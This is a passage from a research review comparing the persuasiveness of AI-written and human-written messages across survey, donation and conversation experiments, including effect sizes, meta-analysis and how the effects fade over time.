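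Political practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting how persuasive messages would be. The public expected larger effects than the messages had, but once Broockman and colleagues accounted for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help either.

Each message had fewer than 400 readers on average, so the measured effects were uncertain, which can make forecasters seem less accurate than they are. However, the same uncertainty applied to both groups of forecasters, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for the professionals.

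*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports a more encouraging result. In that study, 1,034 academics, behavioral science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect mask-wearing among Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions correlated with the actual effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one subject are much weaker evidence than 172 messages on 21 issues.

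Neither study directly tests the judgments in a paired survey, because predicting a message's effect on the public is a different task from saying which of two messages convinces you. But both are relevant to the practice of generating ten AI drafts and keeping the best. If the editor can't tell which draft will change more minds, the chosen draft may win more paired comparisons but persuade no better than the other nine.

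### Donation appeals by GPT-4.5 and by people

Few comparisons of AI and human messages have measured both judgments and behavior. The most useful is *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), which reports two experiments on short appeals for cancer research charities.

Each participant saw six social media posts for six real charities, all on one page. GPT-4.5 wrote three of them and people wrote the other three, all within 280 characters and unlabeled. Participants rated each post on three seven-point scales, such as whether it was convincing and whether it made them want to donate. They could also click "Like" or "Dislike", and they divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities however they chose. The researchers randomized the order of these tasks and paid out the donations.

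In Study 1, 16 students and postgraduates trained in behavioral science wrote the human posts. In Study 2, the writers were 164 Americans recruited through Prolific, and those who wrote the ten most successful posts each won $10. After exclusions, 658 people took part in Study 1 and 642 in Study 2.

| | GPT-4.5 posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: mean rating (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.84 |
| Study 1: share of bonus given to each post | 14.2% | 12.7% |
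| Study 2: mean rating (1–7) | 4.81 | 4.46 |
| Study 2: share of bonus given to each post | 13.3% | 10.5% |

GPT-4.5's posts got significantly higher ratings and raised significantly more money than human posts in both studies. The amounts were tiny. In Study 1, the average GPT-4.5 post raised 1.42 cents per participant, about 12% more than the 1.27 cents raised by the average human post. In Study 2, GPT-4.5's posts raised about 27% more.

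GPT-4.5's lead was larger in ratings than in donations. Measured against the full spread of answers, it was about 0.16 standard deviations in ratings and 0.08 in donations in Study 1, and about 0.21 and 0.13 in Study 2. Judging by ratings alone would therefore identify the more effective source but overstate its advantage by up to a factor of two. Caffier and colleagues report a larger effect for the Study 1 ratings (d = 0.23), apparently after setting aside differences between generous and strict raters.

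The design may have made the two measures agree more than they otherwise would. The same people rated the posts and divided the money, so someone who had just called a post convincing may have wanted to act consistently. All six posts were on the same page, which Caffier and colleagues acknowledge may have led people to compare them directly. And because every participant saw both kinds of post and had a fixed bonus to divide, the experiments show how people split their donations but not whether AI appeals would increase the total. To test that, a charity would need to show some people only AI posts and others only human ones.

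### Where ratings and donations disagreed

Ratings were a worse guide to persuasion when Caffier and colleagues also varied whether the posts suited their readers. They divided participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some posts addressed the reader's own group, some were generic, and some addressed an opposite group, so a religious, right-leaning older man might see a post written for secular, left-leaning young women.

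In Study 1, tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and mismatched posts did worse than tailored ones in both ratings and donations. Ratings and donations showed different patterns in Study 2, where the human writers addressed people like themselves.

| Study 2 posts | Rating, GPT-4.5 | Rating, human | Share of bonus, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.93 | 4.53 | 13.7% |
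| Generic | 4.94 | 4.40 | 11.1% |
| Tailored to an opposite group | 4.55 | 4.44 | 11.0% |

Tailored posts raised significantly more than generic ones, but readers didn't rate them significantly higher. GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts got practically identical ratings. A charity that relied on ratings would have seen no reason to tailor its appeals and would have missed a gain of 2.6 percentage points, almost as large as GPT-4.5's lead over the human writers. Readers also rated mismatched GPT-4.5 posts clearly lower than generic ones, although mismatched and generic posts raised nearly the same amount when GPT-4.5's and the human writers' posts are combined.

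Tailoring may increase giving more than readers realize, but the gain appeared in only one of the two studies, so it could be partly due to chance.

### Other AI studies with both measures

Other recent studies that measured both outcomes provide less evidence about how AI compares with human writers, because they compared AI texts with something other than human-written persuasive messages. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tested humorous and threatening messages by ChatGPT against a neutral text about how tobacco plants grow. Readers judged the ChatGPT messages more effective and also saw smoking as riskier after reading them. The two measures agreed, but almost any anti-smoking message should do better than a neutral text on both.

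*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared an extroverted chatbot with an introverted one. Participants rated them about equally persuasive (3.63 and 3.58), and the chatbots changed opinions by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.200). Participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved further toward it, as one would expect, since they had more room to move. Because the chatbots were nearly tied on both measures, the study can't show whether ratings would have identified a more persuasive one.

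Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that judgments may overstate persuasion, partly because people give answers that seem socially desirable. They used judgments only when a study had no measure closer to a real change, which was the case for two of their 12 results, both from the early study of GPT-3's vaccine messages. Overstatement would bias a comparison between AI and human messages if it were greater for one than the other. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, measured people's own policy views because making a message more appealing doesn't necessarily make it change attitudes.

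### What one win is worth

Suppose that, 60% of the time, the message that wins a paired survey is also the one that would change more opinions, which is close to O'Keefe's figure. If an AI message and a human message are equally likely to be better beforehand, and the AI message wins the survey, the chance that it is better rises from 50% to 60%, leaving a 40% chance that the human message would change more opinions.

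Prior evidence can outweigh a single win. If a skilled consultant wrote the human message, and the AI message had only a 30% chance of being better beforehand, the chance after it wins is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39

The human message would still be the better bet.

Adding respondents doesn't help identify the more effective message if readers as a group prefer the less effective one. A lopsided preference may be more reliable than a narrow one, because a large difference in quality is easier to see, but researchers would have to check that against measured effects.

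The survey still has some value for someone who must choose between two messages. If one moves opinion 1 point more than the other, choosing at random loses half a point on average compared with always choosing the better one. Following a survey that picks the better message 60% of the time loses 0.4 points, so the survey recovers a fifth of the loss. That may be worthwhile if the survey is cheap and the message will reach millions of people.

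### Whether many pairs average out the errors

A researcher who uses many pairs to test whether AI messages are generally more persuasive doesn't need to judge every pair correctly, as long as the mistakes favor AI and human messages equally often.

Suppose that the AI message is truly better in a share s of the pairs, and that the survey picks the better message 60% of the time whichever source wrote it. The share of pairs that the AI wins is then

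0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

If the AI message is better in 50% of the pairs, people choose it in 50% of them. If it is better in 80%, they choose it in only 56%. The errors hide most of the AI's advantage but don't reverse it.

Recovering the true figure takes very many pairs, because sampling error in the share of wins becomes five times as large in s. With 40 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points on the share of wins and 77 points on s, and the margin on s is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 pairs, it is about 3 points on the share of wins and 15 on s.

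Averaging fails if readers' mistakes lean toward one source. LLM text is usually fluent and free of typing errors, and readers may take that polish for persuasiveness. Suppose they pick the better message 70% of the time when the AI wrote it, but only 50% of the time when a person did. If each source is better in half of the pairs, the judgments are still right 60% of the time overall. But the AI wins

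0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

of the pairs, although its messages are no more persuasive. A researcher who assumed that the errors were evenly balanced would put 60% into the earlier formula and conclude that the AI message was better in every pair. Adding pairs would only make this wrong answer look more certain.

Consistent results don't rule out such a bias. In the debate survey, Robinson and colleagues found that their overall ranking of debaters was highly stable even though individual judges often disagreed, but a shared taste for polished text would also produce a stable ranking.

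The donation study is better evidence, since it used about 300 posts from each source in Study 1 and measured what people did with money. GPT-4.5's posts were more polished, with longer words, a more varied vocabulary and more moral and positive language, and they were harder to read by standard formulas. Donations rose along with ratings, which suggests that readers weren't merely mistaking polish for persuasiveness. Polish may still explain why GPT-4.5's lead was larger in ratings than in donations. The result comes from one model and one kind of charity, and the same GPT-4.5 posts appeared in both studies, so it doesn't show that people's judgments would be equally trustworthy for vaccine leaflets or political arguments.

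Researchers can check for a shared bias by testing the same pairs in a randomized experiment, with separate readers for each message. They only need to compare the average attitude change for all the AI messages with the average for all the human ones, not identify the better message in every pair. If the judges prefer the AI message in most pairs but the two averages are the same, they were probably responding to something other than persuasiveness.

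## Experiments that measure changed opinions and behaviour

In the early experiments, single AI messages changed readers' opinions about as much as human ones did. In some later ones, the AI messages did modestly better. AI has done much better in live text conversations, where it can write far more than a person in the same time.

### GPT-3 against lay writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments that Bai and colleagues ran with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. In the first two, people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one text and rated their support again. The text was a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, a message by another online participant, or an AI message that someone had picked from a set of five. The control group instead read a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. In the first experiment, the human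 writers knew that the most persuasive message would earn its author $100.

Compared with the neutral text, the AI messages raised support for a smoking ban in public places by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between the AI and human messages was significant. On average, giving more weight to the more precise difference, the AI messages raised support by 0.3 points less than the human ones, with a 95% interval from 1.3 points less to 0.7 points more. That rules out a large AI advantage, but 0.7 points would still be about a quarter of the human messages' effect.

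The AI messages were also longer (237 words against 200) but no more persuasive. Having a person choose from five AI drafts increased the AI messages' effect by 0.9 points, just short of statistical significance (−0.01 to 1.88). In the third experiment, which had no human-written messages, AI messages raised support for four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, by an average of 3.2 points.

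### Larger models and professional writers

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Each model wrote three messages on each of 10 issues, and the researchers supplied the human messages. The control group gave their opinions without reading anything. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each doubling in size added about 0.9. No model, including the most advanced, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

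The larger models did better mostly because they wrote coherently and argued for the side they were given. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already did both every time, so the researchers expected even larger models to write single messages that were only slightly more persuasive. Their data can't show whether they were right, because later models may have improved in ways unrelated to coherence or size. The most advanced models they tested are now more than two years old.

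*Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for AI because it compares GPT-4 with professional writers. Eight US political consultants wrote 18 messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, three for each side of each issue. GPT-4 wrote messages on the same positions, with a target length of 187 words, the consultants' average. The 4,955 participants gave their opinions after reading three messages from one type of author, or none if they were in the control group.

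GPT-4 moved opinions 3.0 points further than the consultants when arguing for a position and 2.4 points further when arguing against one. Nearly all of this lead came from right-leaning messages, such as those in favor of deportations, where GPT-4 led by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On left-leaning messages, the two sources were within 1.5 points of each other and no difference was significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, so GPT-4's lead may have come mainly from cases where they had to argue for something they didn't believe. The safest reading is that in late 2023 GPT-4 could match these consultants on left-leaning messages, in a format they may rarely use.

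### Newer single-message tests

The persuasion experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested 7,996 British readers in June 2026. To produce the messages, people listed their reasons for a political opinion and then wrote a paragraph explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from the same list, and the person could edit it. Because both paragraphs came from the same reasons, comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the writing. Each reader saw two AI-assisted paragraphs, two human-written ones and an off-topic control text, each paired with a different proposition. Readers gave their opinion on each proposition before and after reading.

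The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Other readers had already rated all the paragraphs on qualities such as clarity and confidence, and the researchers chose the 200 pairs where AI had changed these ratings most and the 200 where it had changed them least. The AI-assisted paragraphs led by 2.9 points in the first group, but there was no significant difference in the second. The overall lead depends on this even split, so it might be larger or smaller in a random sample of pairs.

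AI changed readers' impressions most when the human paragraph was weak, so the 2.9 points may largely measure how much AI helps poor writers. The design also favored the AI, because the researchers left out pairs where the writer preferred their own paragraph, and the writers were asked to explain their opinions, with no reward for persuading anyone. Even so, this is good evidence that AI text can persuade slightly better than ordinary people's unpolished prose. The models date from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 may do better.

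In a randomized trial reported in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), 206 people read a single AI message and 221 read patient material written by experts. The AI message raised people's intention to take a stool test by 4.8 points more than the expert material did (interval 0.9 to 8.7). For colonoscopy, the difference was only 0.4 points (−2.6 to 3.4). Compared with no message, the AI message raised intention by 11.9 points for the stool test and 5.5 for colonoscopy. The trial did not measure whether people went for screening.

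| Experiment | Human writers | Control group | AI lead over human text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban | Online participants | Neutral text | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Bai and colleagues, assault weapons ban | Online participants | Neutral text | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 24 models | Researchers | No message | No model significantly ahead |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, consultants | Eight political consultants | No message | 3.0 arguing for, 2.4 arguing against |
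| *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* | Members of the public | Off-topic text | 1.4 |
| *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* | Experts | No message | 4.8 stool test, 0.4 colonoscopy |

### What the pooled evidence says

Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the gap between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations:

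g = J × (mean for AI − mean for humans) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of people's answers, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means the AI-written messages had a larger measured effect than the human-written ones.

The analysis found no clear average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The pooled effect size (g) was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the AI's average lead is 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 ahead.

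The average is near zero, but it is a poor guide to any particular comparison because the results varied so much. I-squared, the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond chance, was 76%, so the AI probably did better than people in some of these settings and worse in others. A rough calculation, treating the 12 estimates as equally precise, suggests that the true g in another study of this kind could lie between about −0.23 and 0.28. On the same 100-point scale, that ranges from the AI being 7 points behind to 8 points ahead.

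Hölbling and colleagues included only studies with independent observations, in which each answer concerned one source. This excluded paired choices, because picking one message means rejecting the other. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the review was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All seven estimates for single messages used older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4). Two of the seven come from Bai and colleagues, so the pooled result partly repeats the findings above.

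The researchers also looked for reasons the studies disagreed. Taken one at a time, the model, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation) made no significant difference. When they put all three into one analysis, conversation favored the AI by 0.49 standard deviations. But that analysis fits six numbers to 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise, so experiments on conversation are a better guide to the effect of format.

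### Talking people into an answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which human persuaders earned a bonus. People took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader chatted with them and argued for one answer to each question, which was correct about half the time. A control group took the quiz alone.

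When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 points for wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy was 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and 62% when a human did.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. The result didn't clearly extend to a second model, DeepSeek V3, which persuaded people 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the human persuaders on the same types of question (p = 0.07).

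Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first quiz question and fell by about a point with each later question, which would leave it at 4 points by the tenth. The drop came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently resisted one of these attempts, they followed Claude less often, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A test based on one short encounter may therefore overstate how much a misleading chatbot could sway someone who uses it repeatedly.

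### Chatbots against a campaign video

Real campaigns mostly rely on ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four chatbots with a 30-to-60-second campaign video in which a person argued that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. Compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5.

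The comparison changes the medium as well as the source. One group typed back and forth with a chatbot, while the other watched a video and couldn't reply. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words, whereas a speaker gets through perhaps 75 to 150 in a video of that length. A person typing for as long as the chatbot might also have been more persuasive than the video. The experiment is therefore more useful to a campaign manager choosing between the two formats than to someone who wants to know whether AI argues better than people.

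The study planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The resulting comparison was 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video. This is weaker evidence because the two groups didn't take part in the same experiment. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but did not include human persuaders.

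### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, so that they too spent time typing to a partner.

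| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still led by 4.6 points. It also led on each of the 10 issues, and no individual human estimate in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average.

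The researchers then invited debaters back to spend eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

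The AI lost its lead when its replies were slowed and shortened to match the debaters'. It normally replied within a second, in about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted version waited 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words per message. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

People were randomly assigned to a version, so the experiment can show how the restriction affected the AI's advantage. But the restriction changed both the delay and the length, and also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more, and once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant lead. This finding is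 a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims separately. Whether the claims were true made little difference.

Some of the chat's rules may have made the human persuaders less effective. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater with prepared paragraphs or a canvasser speaking to someone at the door might do better. Hackenburg led or co-wrote much of the research on AI conversation, so the result from Chen and colleagues, a separate team, is valuable support despite its weaker comparison.

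### Why conversation may favor AI

A person writing a single message can spend an afternoon looking up figures, showing a draft to a colleague and cutting the dull parts. The AI finishes in seconds, but readers of a leaflet don't see how quickly it was written. If the person and the AI also have the same word limit, the AI can't use its speed to say more.

In conversation, human persuaders lose their extra time to write. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI sent about 6.5 messages per conversation, or roughly 1,900 words, while the coached debaters sent 4.7, or about 280 words. Someone reading as much as the AI wrote may find more arguments that suit them, or may take the amount as a sign of a strong case, as readers sometimes do with long messages.

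Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer the reader's own objections. This may help it persuade, but it doesn't by itself explain why the AI beats people, because human persuaders can do it too. The slower AI could also answer objections, and it only matched the debaters.

AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, at least on political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o moved British adults' opinions 2.9 points further than reading a single message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. These are increases of 41% and 52%, which implies that the single messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or a little more. The single messages were fixed at 200 words, though, so part of the gain may come from the extra text in a conversation rather than from the exchange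 itself.

Other experiments found no such gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI message with messages tailored to the reader and with an interactive version meant to make people think harder. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. In the cancer-screening trial, people who talked to a chatbot spent about three minutes longer than those who read the single AI message, but their intentions to get screened were no higher. One good message may contain most of what a reader needs to know about a simple topic.

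Some evidence also counts against the idea that information is what persuades. Chen and colleagues told some of their chatbots to rely on facts and evidence. On average this instruction made no difference, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Both sets of results can be right, because telling a model to use facts isn't the same as letting it write more, and all of these chatbots wrote at length anyway. Still, the evidence best supports the narrower claim that AI loses its lead over skilled people when it has to write as little and as slowly as they do, and it is less certain why the extra output persuades.

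If speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead, it should shrink when people can prepare. Researchers could test this by letting debaters write long answers to likely objections in advance and paste them into the chat. They could also give each side a week to write one 2,000-word text, which would keep the volume and remove the time pressure.

### From opinions to actions

A message that changes someone's opinion may not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured how AI conversations affected people's attitudes and behavior, such as signing a petition, and found no correlation between the two effects. Prompting the AI to give people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to change their behavior. How much people said they had learned also predicted changes in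 attitude (r = 0.85) but not in behavior (r = −0.16).

AI's persuasive advantage in conversation seems to depend on supplying a lot of information, which may change opinions without changing behaviour. For example, a chatbot could convince people that vaccination is worthwhile and still get no more of them to the clinic than a short reminder with the opening hours.

AI has, however, raised more than professional canvassers when the donations were small. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and others with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with participants who had an unrelated chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked with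 the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in earlier research on political action, so its lead comes from a well-chosen strategy as well as the model's skill.

Single texts have also affected how people use money. In experiments by Caffier and colleagues, short donation appeals written by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than human-written ones. In another study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 802 readers were given 20 pence with each paragraph they read and could entrust any of it to the author, who might return more. They entrusted 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, but this measures trust in the writer, not agreement with the argument.

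All of these decisions involved pennies that the researchers had just given participants. People may be harder to persuade when they have to spend their own money, take a morning off for an appointment or vote against their usual party.

### Outside the laboratory

One objection to these experiments is that AI's influence on opinion isn't easy to see, even though hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and campaigns already use AI to text voters. If AI could shift opinion by 13 points, its influence should be easy to see by now.

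One reason is that most of those people aren't talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The experiments also had people's attention, which real campaigns struggle to get. Participants had agreed to take part, were paid about £12 an hour and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a voter can delete an unexpected text.

The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the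 canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Some effect lasted for months, so participants were probably not just saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Few people would keep that up for most of a year. But a lead of 1.5 points is much less alarming than one of 5 or 6.

An invented campaign shows how these limits combine. Suppose that it holds 5,000 AI conversations a day for 60 days in a state with 6 million voters. It reaches 300,000 people, or 5% of them. If every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory and nothing faded, average opinion in the state would move by

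0.05 × 12.9 = 0.65 points

With the effect that remained months later, it would move by about 0.1 points (0.05 × 1.9). If the other side ran the same campaign, much of this would cancel out.

The same calculation weakens the objection. In a poll of 1,000 people whose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the average is about 1.9 points. A shift of 0.65 points would be too small to detect, even though it might matter in a close contest. The absence of a visible change therefore rules out an enormous effect across the whole population, but it is weak evidence about whether the laboratory results hold for the people who actually have these conversations.

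The effects could also grow. A conversation costs very little, so a campaign could hold many more of them or return to the same people before the effect fades. It is unknown whether repetition adds to the effect, and the quiz experiment suggests that it might reduce it if people catch the AI misleading them.

Single messages face the same problem of attention on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI-written leaflet moves its readers 1 point further than a health department's own leaflet, and a fifth of households read the leaflets they receive. The average gain across all households is then 0.2 points. The department could check whether that gain is worthwhile by sending each leaflet to a random set of addresses and counting vaccinations. If about 30% of people would get vaccinated anyway, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take around 130,000 people in each group. That is far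 beyond most survey budgets, but a national mailing already reaches more people.
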